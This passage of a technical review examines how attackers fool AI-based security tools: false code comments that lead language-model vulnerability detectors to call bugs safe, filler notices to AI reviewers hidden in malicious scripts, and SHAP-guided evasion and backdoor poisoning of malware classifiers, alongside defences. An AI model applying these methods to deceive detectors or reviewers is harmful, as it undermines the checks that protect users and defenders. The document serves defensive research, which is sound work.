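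Source code gives an attacker even more room for persuasion, because programmers routinely write comments explaining why code is safe. In *ALIBI*, an unrelated paper with the same short title, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested whether false comments could hide vulnerabilities. They used 125 newly written pieces of code, based on real software, that each contained a null-pointer dereference, a bug in which a program tries to use a memory address that was never filled in and usually crashes.

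The attacker was itself a language model, Qwen3.6-27B. It submitted the code to a detector, read the detector's explanation, and identified the assumption behind the verdict. It then wrote a comment claiming that some check elsewhere made the bug impossible. It tried ten styles of comment and could revise each one five times, for up to 60 versions per bug. The comments did not change how the program ran.

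| Detector | Underlying model | Bugs found before the attack, of 125 | Of those, bugs called safe after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 115 | 112 (97%) |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 113 | 103 (91%) |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 111 | 106 (95%) |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 105 | 105 (100%) |

The success rates are very high, but they come from tests with a persistent attacker and weak models. Two of the detectors use small models, and the other two use models from 2024. On the first attempt, each style of comment succeeded only 15% to 37% of the time. The attacker also needs to run the same detector privately and read its full explanations, which is realistic for open-source tools but less so for a company's internal system.

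Comments that imitated a step-by-step security analysis worked best, eventually succeeding in 81% of cases. Fake reports from analysis tools reached 70% to 74%, about the same as a plain one-line note at 69%. Fake test results did worse than the plain note, at 46%. In one case, a detector's reasoning included the caveat that passing tests may not cover every real situation.

In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's examples, the false claims reappear in the explanations. One example uses code from Oniguruma, a library for matching text patterns. OpenVul first reported, correctly, that an error could leave an address empty. The attacker added a comment saying that Frama-C, a tool for proving facts about programs, had proved this could never happen. OpenVul then called the code safe and gave the nonexistent proof as a reason. Its explanation accurately named Frama-C as a source for the conclusion, so a careful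 reader could have asked to see the proof.

VulTrial is meant to be more careful. One instance of its model plays a security researcher who looks for bugs, another plays the author who defends the code, and a third acts as a review board. In the Oniguruma case, the "researcher" objected that the comment's claim might not always hold. The "author" repeated the claim as a design guarantee, and the "board" accepted it, although the correct explanation was in the transcript. In 70% of the successful attacks, even the "researcher" accepted the false claim.

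Vul-RAG, which looks up similar past vulnerabilities before judging new code, failed in a different way. In half of the successful attacks, the comment changed the search results, so the past case that had led to the correct verdict no longer appeared.

### Too much to read

An attacker can also surround malicious code with so much other material that the model misses it. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found a customer's script containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, saying that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment. Its researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, just over half of them for phishing, and asked seven unnamed models for verdicts, making 18,400 requests in all.

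| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no notices | Detected, 1 notice | Detected, 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Averaged over all 100 scripts, detection barely changed, at about 67% without notices, 65% with one and 67% with 20. But 20 notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67% and raised another's from 65% to 75%. A thousand notices raised the rate for five of the seven models, apparently because so much repetition looked suspicious.

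Cloudflare's report emphasises a "bypass zone" in which notices make up less than 1% of a file. Detection there was 53%, compared with 67% for the unaltered scripts. This comparison is probably misleading because a few notices amount to less than 1% mainly in large files, and the models missed most of the largest files with or without notices.

Size made a far bigger difference, which led Cloudflare to conclude that hiding malicious code in a large script works better than lying about it. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the notices, not the size. The large scripts may have differed in other ways, and the researchers shortened 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, which could have removed the malicious part. A cleaner test would pad the same small script with increasing amounts of harmless code.

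Large files are likely to cause problems for language models. A standard model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Raff and colleagues note that a single malware sample can amount to billions of tokens. Cutting the file down removes information. Programs also jump from place to place, so related instructions may be far apart, while language models tend to rely on nearby text. Malware authors were padding files to hinder analysis long before language models existed.

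Some attackers now add filler aimed at language models. ESET mentions a JavaScript package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process at once. IT Brew reports that Sublime Security, an email security company, found phishing messages with long stretches of hidden filler that seemed designed to make AI filters process mostly harmless text. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, thinks the senders are still finding out what works.

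An explanation of a padded file can be accurate but useless. It may correctly describe thousands of lines of ordinary library code without mentioning the few that steal passwords. An analyst who checked each statement against the file would find no errors in the explanation.

### Separating claims from facts

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Choi and colleagues told Gemini to treat all text and metadata from the file as attacker-controlled, and any claims in them about the file as unproven. The cover story turned 29 of the 35 verdicts benign in a fresh run without this warning, and 15 with it. This is an improvement, but they didn't let the attacker adapt the story to the new instructions.

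Wu and Nita-Rotaru did let the attacker adapt, and found that instructions of this kind gave little protection and sometimes made the attack more successful. Asking the detector to analyse the code before considering the comments, within the same response, also helped little. Choi and colleagues' result may therefore overstate the protection against an attacker who gets several attempts.

Separating the comments from the code worked better. In one version, a separate request analyses the code with all comments removed. A second request then gives the detector the comments and that analysis, which the detector may revise only if it finds a mistake. This helped substantially where it suited the detector's design. On all four detectors, the strongest defence was to have another language model first remove any comment it couldn't confirm from the visible code.

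Cloudflare recommends removing all comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones, so that a harmless-sounding name can't sway the model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject complete removal, citing earlier findings that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. Both positions are reasonable for their own tasks. A vulnerability detector may need a comment because it is the only description of what legitimate code is supposed to do, while a malware scanner loses little by ignoring the comments in a suspicious script. Compiled malware is harder to clean because its readable text may include the web addresses it contacts as well as misleading claims about its purpose.

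For compiled programs, Choi and colleagues propose that ordinary software should check a file's claims before the model sees them. If a file names a security company as its maker, the software can examine the file's digital signature, compare the name on the certificate with the claimed maker, and check whether the file's size and version match that company's products. It then labels each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model no longer has to judge from the wording whether the maker's name is true.

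The results of such checks must reach the model through a channel that the attacker can't write to. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker forged reports from analysis tools, and the Mac program that SentinelLABS examined contained forged messages from the analysis system. If real and forged results arrive in the same block of text, the model again has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Choi and colleagues did not test these checks. An "unverified" label often wouldn't settle whether a file is malicious, because many harmless programs have no digital signature. The label does remove support for a cover story, which leaves the model to judge the program by what its code appears to do.

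## What happens when analysts trust an explanation, or attackers read it?

A false explanation does harm when an analyst acts on it, and even a true one can if an attacker reads it and learns which features to change.

### What a false explanation can cost

Suppose an intruder controls a file server, and the detector correctly flags traffic between that server and an employee's laptop. If the explanation points to the laptop's behaviour, the analyst may wipe the laptop and leave the intruder on the server. If it instead lists features that usually accompany false alarms, the analyst may close a real alert. Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe a medical parallel to the first mistake in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. An attacker alters a scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.

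An explanation can waste analysts' time even if it changes no decision. In the earlier queueing example, the average alert waited 27 minutes. If confusing explanations added 18 seconds to each six-minute investigation, the average wait would double to 54 minutes.

A misled auditor can do more lasting damage, because a flawed detector that passes an audit will go on missing the same attacks.

### Approving a model for the wrong reasons

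In *How do I fool you?*, an early experiment on this kind of approval, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They made it rely on race and gender, which law students had told them it should not use, and ignore prior time in jail and prior failures to appear in court, which the students wanted it to use.

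The classifier was a readable set of rules, so some of the 41 law students could see the actual rules. The others saw one of three substitute sets of rules, presented as an explanation of the classifier. All the students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions the wanted features | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
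|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten people per row, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the jump from 9.1% to 88% is too large to be due to chance.

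The misleading explanations agreed with the classifier almost all the time because other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani measure agreement as fidelity,

$$1-\Pr\bigl[E(x)\neq B(x)\bigr]$$

where $B$ is the classifier and $E$ is the explanation. They prove that an explanation can have a fidelity of 1 and still name the wrong feature. Suppose that in a phishing test set, the pages without HTTPS are exactly those with a number in place of a domain name. A detector that checks only for HTTPS then agrees on every page with an explanation that mentions only the numeric address. An auditor who approved the detector on that basis would expect it to catch a numeric address with HTTPS, and it wouldn't.

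Six more students could explore the classifier interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result makes sense because these students could choose which features to examine. Security auditors might be easier to mislead, because few features of a file or network connection are as clearly unacceptable as race is in a bail decision.

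### How security analysts respond to wrong verdicts

The closest test on security staff is a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each, all of which Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and could open a text file with its reasons. Bono told them that about 95% of the agent's benign verdicts were correct. A control group of 52 worked without the agent.

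The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some. Each analyst with the agent received one malicious email falsely labeled benign, along with the reasons the agent had given for a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the reasons for a genuine one. Analysts with the agent missed 46% of these malicious emails, while the control group missed 17%. Falsely labeling harmless emails malicious had little effect. Analysts with the agent wrongly judged 54% of those emails malicious, compared with 48% for the control group, which saw no verdicts. Chance could explain that difference.

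The false reasons may have caused only part of the damage. Bono changed the verdict and the reasons together, and some analysts may never have opened the file. The first group also saw these emails late in the queue, among others the agent had called harmless, while the control group saw its emails in random order.

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent calls benign, since they mostly agree with those verdicts. When the agent made no mistakes, analysts who reviewed only its malicious verdicts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and 83% of that gain came from skipping the rest. But attackers try to cause false benign verdicts, and skipping those emails would remove a check that still caught 54% of those errors.

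Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied the effect of the explanation itself on 57 participants who had experience with AI but were not necessarily security analysts. Each participant judged 20 alerts from a drone network. The detector was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw only the detector's verdicts, another had a dashboard with SHAP attributions and other explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

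| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgment when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but participants who had them scored barely above the 70% they would have got by accepting every verdict. That may be acceptable when a detector is usually right. When an attacker has already fooled the detector, the last row matters most, and there the explanations did harm. That row's figures are based on at most six wrong verdicts per person, and the statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is uncertain.

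*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites earlier experiments with a similar result, in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

The detector's mistakes in the drone study were unintentional, whereas *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion, though on general-knowledge questions. A language model argued for correct and incorrect answers in the same range of styles, and 205 people from a US university and a crowdwork site rated their trust from 1 to 7. When participants said the explanation had decided their rating, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The two most persuasive styles combined a neutral tone with citations or statistics, much like the code comment that cited a nonexistent Frama-C proof.

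No published study appears to have tested how security analysts respond to explanations that an attacker has manipulated. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little research even on how ordinary trust signals affect analysts' decisions. Some user studies of intrusion alerts, such as *ContextBuddy* (2025), recruited non-experts. A direct test would keep the verdict fixed, swap the genuine explanation for one produced by a working attack, and count how many analysts changed their minds. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes software that could do this counting, since it logs each time a participant reverses a triage decision after reading an explanation.

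### When a person would notice

Without such a test, the best guide is a theoretical framework from Vadillo and colleagues. A reader can notice that a verdict contradicts their own view of the input, that the reasons don't support the verdict, or that the reasons differ from the ones they would have given. What the reader knows determines how many of these mismatches the attacker must avoid. The security examples in this table are illustrations.

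| Reader | What the attacker has to get right | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks in time | The verdict only | Software that admits or blocks files automatically |
| No expertise | The verdict, with almost any explanation | An employee whose antivirus product clears a file |
| Medium expertise | Reasons that fit the verdict or the visible features of the input | A junior analyst triaging alerts |
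| High expertise | An ambiguous input for which the wrong reasons are also plausible | A specialist taking a program apart |

Vadillo and colleagues cite malware classification as a task where the user has no expertise, because the criteria are hidden. This describes an antivirus user better than an analyst, who can examine the file. The backdoor in the Android malware detector would probably fool a junior analyst, because it backed a benign verdict with benign features. The cover story that presented malware as a security product might even fool a specialist, because the same behaviour supports either verdict.

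The framework also includes an attack on experts who are already wrong. If an analyst mistakes an intrusion for routine maintenance and the detector classifies it differently, the attacker can alter the traffic so that the detector's verdict matches the analyst's mistaken view and nothing looks inconsistent.

### Attributions as a list of things to change

An attacker can read a ranking of features as a list of changes to try. In the Android example from the start, the app scored 0.9, with attributions of 0.55 for permission to send text messages and 0.25 for a web connection. Removing the permission lowers the score to 0.2, while removing the connection lowers it only to 0.5, so the higher-ranked feature is the better one to remove.

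A ranking is still an imperfect guide. Removing the permission lowers the score by 0.7, not 0.55, and a ranking by importance alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower a number. A counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change to alter the verdict, is more useful to an attacker. The interfaces that Nguyen and colleagues tested showed the old and new value of each feature involved.

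In *Minimal but Lethal*, Siqueira, Lui and colleagues used SHAP to evade an intrusion detector for medical monitoring equipment. The data contained 16,318 records, each with 35 network features and eight medical ones, such as heart rate. They assumed that an insider had leaked the detector, a boosted-tree model. For each of two types of attack, they used SHAP to shortlist three features, tested how much changing each one reduced detection, and chose one. For comparison, they ran HopSkipJump, which uses no explanations.

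| Attack type | F1 before | F1 after changing one feature | Evasion with one feature | Evasion with HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering patient data | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Spoofing | 81% | 12% | 93% | 100% |

The detector had already missed 66 of the 240 spoofing records before they were altered, so the evasion rates for spoofing overstate the effect of both methods. SHAP reduced the number of features the attacker had to change, but it did not make evasion more successful than HopSkipJump did. Changing fewer features would matter in network traffic, where protocol rules fix many features or tie them together. But SHAP's shortlist alone was not enough, because one of the three features it suggested for the data-altering attack left the F1 score at 99% however far Siqueira and colleagues moved it. They changed only the feature values and did not send altered traffic.

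They chose to spoof the source port, a number that a computer often picks more or less arbitrarily. A detector that depends on it has probably learned a quirk of the test network. A defender who saw the same attributions could have found and fixed the flaw.

In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) tried a similar approach on an electricity-grid test network that used Modbus, an industrial communication protocol. The attacker knew everything about two detectors, a support vector machine and a random forest. Both relied most on the same two features, the Modbus address and the message length. Sánchez Collado changed the address by up to 59% of its normal range and the length by up to 40%.

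| Malicious traffic | Detected by support vector machine, before and after | Detected by random forest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a device with requests | 94.8% → 0% | 94.8% → 1.0% |
| Modifying data in transit | 88.9% → 0% | 88.9% → 100% |
| Intercepting traffic | 0% → 0% | 5.6% → 0% |

In one case the attack backfired, and the random forest detected all the modified data. This may be because the forest's importance measure reflects how well a feature separates the classes, not which of its values look benign. The table compares guided changes with no changes, so it doesn't show how much the ranking helped. Changing two other features by similar amounts might have worked too. The attack also changed feature values, not real packets.

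### Choosing a backdoor with SHAP

Attributions can also help an attacker plant a backdoor. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) introduced what they describe as the first general method for doing this to classifiers that use lists of features.

Security companies often train classifiers on files from public threat feeds. Anyone can submit files to these feeds, and several antivirus engines label them. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger pattern, and the engines correctly label them benign. A classifier trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a benign program, so the attacker can add it to malware.

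The trigger is a combination of feature values, and SHAP helps choose them. In the most effective version against boosted trees, the attacker adds up the absolute attributions of each feature over all files and picks the features with the largest totals. For each one, the attacker then picks the value $v$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{c_v}+\beta\sum_{x_v\in X}|S_{x_v}|$$

Here $c_v$ is the number of times the value occurs in the data $X$, the sum is the total of the absolute attributions it receives, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two. The formula favours common values that the classifier doesn't associate strongly with either class. Common values help the poisoned files blend in, and weak associations are easier to overwrite.

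Severi and colleagues tested this on EMBER's 600,000 training files, each with 2,351 features. They poisoned 1% of the files with an eight-feature trigger. The resulting boosted-tree classifier detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, although a clean classifier had caught all of it. Poisoning raised the false-positive rate by less than 0.001, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

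Most of EMBER's features are hard to control in a real program. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set 17 of them without breaking Windows programs. The attack was weaker when limited to these features, but poisoning 2% of the files made it about as effective as the unrestricted attack at 1%.

### Would it help to withhold explanations?

Defenders might consider keeping attributions secret if attackers can use them. A counterfactual explanation can show an attacker exactly what to change, and attributions can reduce the number of changes needed. Siqueira and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Kuppa and Le-Khac in which explanations helped outsiders copy a model and infer whose data it was trained on. More people may also start seeing explanations. The EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, and Sánchez Collado expects explanations to reach outside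 auditors and the companies that integrate such systems.

But secrecy does little against an attacker who can compute the explanations independently. In both network studies, the attacker had the detector and could extract feature rankings from it. An attacker without the detector can train a substitute. Severi and colleagues computed SHAP values on a neural network and used them to choose a trigger for the boosted-tree classifier. Poisoning 1% of the training files still reduced the classifier's accuracy on malware with the trigger by about 82 percentage points.

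That attacker knew which features the classifier used and had its training data. When Severi and colleagues restricted the attacker to the 17 editable features and a fifth of the data, accuracy fell by only about 11 points with 1% of the files poisoned and by about 40 points with 4%. Keeping the features and training data secret may therefore protect a defender more than keeping the explanations secret. An attacker who could query the real classifier did better, reducing accuracy on malware with the trigger to 44.6% by using only the classifier's outputs to compute SHAP values for the editable features.

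Without explanations, defenders would also lose a way to diagnose evasions. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, used explanations to examine successful evasions of malware and image classifiers. On average, 36% of the feature changes had pushed the classifier towards the original, correct verdict. For 45% of the altered inputs, the changes were only weakly linked to the features behind the new verdict. Counting successful evasions would not have revealed this. A defender can use such an analysis to find which features make a classifier vulnerable, but an attacker could use it to drop the changes that don't help.

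The value of this check depends on who uses it and how. An engineer who looks for a suspicious dependence on the source port can learn something that accuracy scores don't show, but an analyst who reads an explanation after each verdict may just agree with the verdicts more often, as the participants in the drone study did.

Defenders can give some users more access to explanations than others. Someone who uploads a file to a public scanner rarely needs a ranking of its features, and eXIAA, an attack that blends traces of one image into another, depends on getting explanations for inputs the attacker supplies. Defenders would therefore lose little by withholding explanations from anonymous users. If engineers and auditors also lost access, they would have a harder time finding shortcuts like the source port, while an attacker with a leaked detector or a good substitute could still compute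 the explanations.

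## Which defences make explanations harder to manipulate?

Withholding explanations from outsiders doesn't stop an attacker from distorting the ones that analysts see. Researchers have therefore tried to make explanations harder to manipulate. Most of this work uses photographs, and researchers' definitions of a robust explanation vary.

### What a robust explanation would have to do

Noppel and Wressnegger sort the competing definitions with a simple scheme. Each definition has a restriction, which selects the pairs of inputs that matter, and a constraint, which limits how much the explanations of such a pair may differ. The restriction can require that the two inputs are close together, that they get the same verdict, or both. The constraint can require that their explanations are similar, that they are identical, or that they change at no more than a fixed rate. One common combination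 is

$$d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(\tilde x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\bigl(h(x),h(\tilde x)\bigr)\le\kappa$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the input and $\kappa$ limits the change in the explanation. To require a bounded rate instead, replace $\kappa$ with $K\,d(x,\tilde x)$. A system can meet such a definition around one particular input or for all inputs.

A bound on how fast an explanation can change gives little protection if the bound is large. In the earlier example with a ripple, $f(x)=x_1+0.01\sin(100x_2)$, the bound is $K=100$, and an attacker who can move the second feature by 0.0314 can change its attribution from 1 to −1, its entire range.

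Requiring identical explanations for all nearby inputs is too strict. If inputs can vary continuously, a series of small steps connects any input to any other, so every input would need the same explanation. A method that always returns one fixed ranking would be perfectly robust, but its explanations would be useless. A test of robustness therefore also has to check that the explanations are still informative.

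Noppel gives the reason for the same-verdict restriction. If a small change turns a "dog" into a "cat", the explanation has to answer a different question, so it should be free to change. The trouble is that different attackers call for different definitions:

- Against a prediction-preserving attack, the same-verdict definition is enough.
- A dual attack changes the verdict, so that definition doesn't cover it. The defender could drop the restriction and demand similar explanations for all nearby inputs.
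- An explanation-preserving attacker would welcome that demand, because a normal-looking explanation for a wrong verdict is exactly what this attacker wants.
- The defender could instead require the explanation to change noticeably whenever the verdict does. That helps a dual attacker who is happy with any new explanation.

Noppel leaves open how extensive these conflicts are. They would disappear if no small change to an input could flip the verdict, which is a reason to make the verdict robust first.

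Even the same-verdict definition can penalise a correct explanation. When the attacker in the earlier malware example signed the file, the verdict stayed the same, but the Shapley values changed a lot because the reasons for the verdict had changed. A defence that suppressed this change in the values would have misinformed the analyst.

### Smoothing the model or the explanation

Small input changes can swing a gradient explanation because the classifier's score surface bends sharply, so an obvious remedy is to flatten the bends. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the explanations of many noisy copies of the input. In the ripple example, if the noise in $x_2$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gradient for the second feature is

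$$\cos(100x_2)\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$$

With $\sigma=0.03$, the exponential factor is about 0.011. The attacker can now move this attribution by about 0.02 instead of 2.

SmoothGrad's averaged explanation no longer describes the classifier's slope at the input itself. This is harmless when the ripple is an accident of training, but not when the sharp bend is a real feature of the detector. SmoothGrad also has to run the network and the explanation method once per copy, so 50 copies take about 50 times as much computation. Replacing the network's ReLU units with softplus, the smooth approximation that attackers use during their search, needs only one run, and Noppel considers it the better option for that reason. But if a team makes the swap only when it computes explanations, the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that classified the input.

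Developers can also train a network to have a smoother surface. Some methods penalise large second derivatives, which they approximate because exact values take a lot of computation. Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) compares the gradient at each training image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy, and penalises differences in direction and size. ATEX flattens the surface in directions at right angles to the gradient.

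Noppel tested CRC and ATEX on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access to the defended network. Neither reliably prevented the attacker from forging a chosen heatmap while keeping the label. Against ordinary evasion, the networks labelled fewer than 10% of the altered images correctly. Both methods train on changes that are not optimised to do damage, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change. The test may be a little harsh on ATEX, because it used GradCAM and took the ATEX settings from a different network design. ATEX's developers had mainly evaluated it on plain gradients.

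A related defence averages several explanation methods instead of several copies. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) shows an image for which an attacker has forged one method's heatmap, but the average of three other methods stays close to normal. This works if the attacker targets only one method. Noppel's backdoored networks fooled three methods at once, which suggests that an attacker who knows which methods are averaged could target them all.

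Smoothing explanations with noise is hard to apply to security data. A DREBIN feature is either 0 or 1, so adding a little noise produces apps that cannot exist, and a manipulated model can be trained to recognise these noisy copies. Decision trees have no useful gradient to smooth.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified explanation comes with a proof that changing the input within a stated distance cannot alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. An exact sufficient reason instead guarantees that the verdict stays the same as long as certain features are fixed.

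The simplest certificate uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at creases. Software estimates the distance from an input to the nearest crease. Within that distance the gradient is constant, so a plain gradient explanation cannot change. The one-variable network from the start, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, has its crease at 1. At $x=2$, no change smaller than 1 can alter the explanation, so the certificate is valid even though the explanation is still the same misleading gradient of zero.

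Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it covers the top-ranked features, which analysts are more likely to read. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that at least a certain number of these features will stay at the top after any change to the input within a fixed distance. According to Noppel, extending this to explanation methods that don't use gradients is an open problem.

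Certificates cover less than they may seem to. Many proofs concern the raw gradient, but the software people use often takes absolute values and merges the colour channels. Noppel also shows that even when each input has a distance within which the guarantee holds, there may be no single distance that works for all inputs. With yes-or-no features, the smallest possible change has length 1, so a certificate for any shorter distance covers no altered app.

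Baniecki and Biecek mention newer certificates that cover small changes to a network's parameters as well as to its inputs. These could help a buyer who worries about tampering, if the tampering was small. The tests used images and tabular personal data, such as credit records.

### Training on the attacks

Rajhans and Khawarey used adversarial training only to protect verdicts. In explanation-aware adversarial training, the network also learns to keep its explanations. Noppel's basic version, X-PGD-AT, minimises

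$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\tilde x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h_\theta(\tilde x),\,h_{\hat\theta}(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

At each step, the defender attacks the current network, with parameters $\theta$, to produce the altered image $\tilde x$. The first term penalises a wrong label for that image. The second penalises any difference between its explanation and the one the original network, $\hat\theta$, produced for the unaltered image. Tying the explanations to the original network prevents the defended network from scoring well by giving every image the same heatmap. An older method, RAR, lacks this safeguard because it only penalises differences between the explanations before and after the attack.

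Noppel compared X-PGD-AT, RAR and the more elaborate versions X-TRADES and X-MART on CIFAR-10 with GradCAM. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, knew the defended network completely and tuned the attack to it. The attack also ran for 500 steps, compared with the 200 the defender used in training. These conditions make this one of the more demanding tests of a defence discussed here.

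One of the attacks was meant to keep the correct label while producing a heatmap in the shape of a square. Seven people judged sample heatmaps, and Noppel used their answers to set the distance at which a heatmap counted as a successful forgery. The table shows how often this attack succeeded for each attack the defender had trained against. Where it gives a range, Noppel had trained against two versions of that attack, one with a chosen heatmap and one without.

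| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT | X-TRADES | X-MART | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evasion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction-preserving | 99–100% | 0–3% | 33–69% | 98–99% |
| Dual | 1–2% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

Apart from X-TRADES, the defences worked against an attack only when the network had been trained on something else. A likely reason is that a prediction-preserving attack pushes the image towards its correct label, which makes the image easy to classify, so the network learns little from it about resisting an attack. Noppel says the underlying reasons remain unclear. The thesis's closing summary, that attacks with a chosen heatmap no longer work, is too strong for three of these four methods.

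Ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, did just as well. All three standard versions reduced this attack's success rate to 0% and took 91 to 96 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 589 to 612 seconds for the four methods in the table. Noppel concludes that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit, and the results support that.

Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, explanation-aware training by roughly 5 to 21 percentage points and ordinary adversarial training generally by more. The standard versions also changed the explanations of unaltered images, by a mean squared error of up to 0.047. That is more than half of the 0.084 that separated a convincing square from an unconvincing one, though Noppel calls the change minimal.

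The defences stopped attackers from dictating the heatmap, but attackers could often still change the label. Under attacks that tried to do both, the defences raised accuracy from 0% to at least 25%, so some defended networks still mislabelled about three quarters of the images.

It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to security. The training covers tiny changes to pixels, but a malware author can add any amount of harmless code as long as the program still works. A defender would need to train on altered programs that still work, and have a fast way to make them.

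### More realistic copies against scaffolding

Smoothing and adversarial training assume that the model was not built to mislead its explanations. Scaffolding is an attack that switches to a harmless decoy model when it detects the artificial copies of an input made by LIME or SHAP. It requires a different defence, and the defender can make those copies harder to recognise.

In the earlier phishing example, the vendor's true model approved every page from one hosting company, while the decoy looked only at the length of the web address. Suppose that the vendor's detector mistakes a randomly chosen share $q$ of SHAP's copies for real pages and passes them to the true model. Shapley values are linear, and both models score the accomplice's page 0, so each attribution becomes

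$$\phi_i=q\,\phi_i(f)+(1-q)\,\phi_i(\psi)$$

Address length had an attribution of −0.5 under the decoy. If it has none under the true model and the hosting company has −0.6 there, the hosting company's attribution becomes the larger in magnitude once $q$ exceeds about 0.45, so imperfect copies can still expose the shortcut.

Baniecki and Biecek describe several ways to get better copies:

- SHAP can draw its replacement values from inputs similar to the one it is explaining.
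- LIME can follow constraints set by the user, such as a rule that lengths must be whole numbers. A large difference between the constrained and ordinary explanations is itself a warning.
- A generative model trained on real data can produce the copies for either method.
- SHAP can fill in absent features with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the statistical relations between features.
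- A filter can compare each copy with its nearest neighbours in real data and discard those that look abnormal.

They report that all five helped against scaffolding. The tests mostly used data about people, such as credit and criminal-justice records.

This approach is sound in principle. If the copies followed exactly the same distribution as real inputs, no detector could tell the two apart better than by guessing, however well the attacker knew the defence. In practice, the copies don't match exactly, and an attacker can retrain the detector on copies made by the new method. More realistic copies also have drawbacks. Conditional SHAP credits features the classifier never uses, and LIME became less stable when El-Mahmoud and colleagues gave it more realistic copies.

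Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried combining LIME and SHAP instead. LIME withstands scaffolding until the attacker's detector becomes fairly accurate and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. They multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine LIME's later failure with SHAP's more gradual one.

Tests of SHLIME used COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, and detectors of varying quality. SHLIME identified the hidden feature more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then got worse gradually. When the same researchers replicated the original attack, LIME alone also resisted it until an F1 score of about 0.75, so SHLIME's main improvement is that it declines more slowly.

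Multiplication seems a poor way to combine the scores. An attacker can hide a feature by driving just one method's score for it to zero, because the product is then zero too. Two negative scores also give a positive product, which reverses the feature's apparent influence.

Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one built for SHLIME. Mia and Pritom have already trained a single detector on both kinds of copies, and it worked against both LIME and SHAP, so it would be the natural attack to try next on SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues also leave open how well SHLIME explains an honest model.

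### Checking the background data

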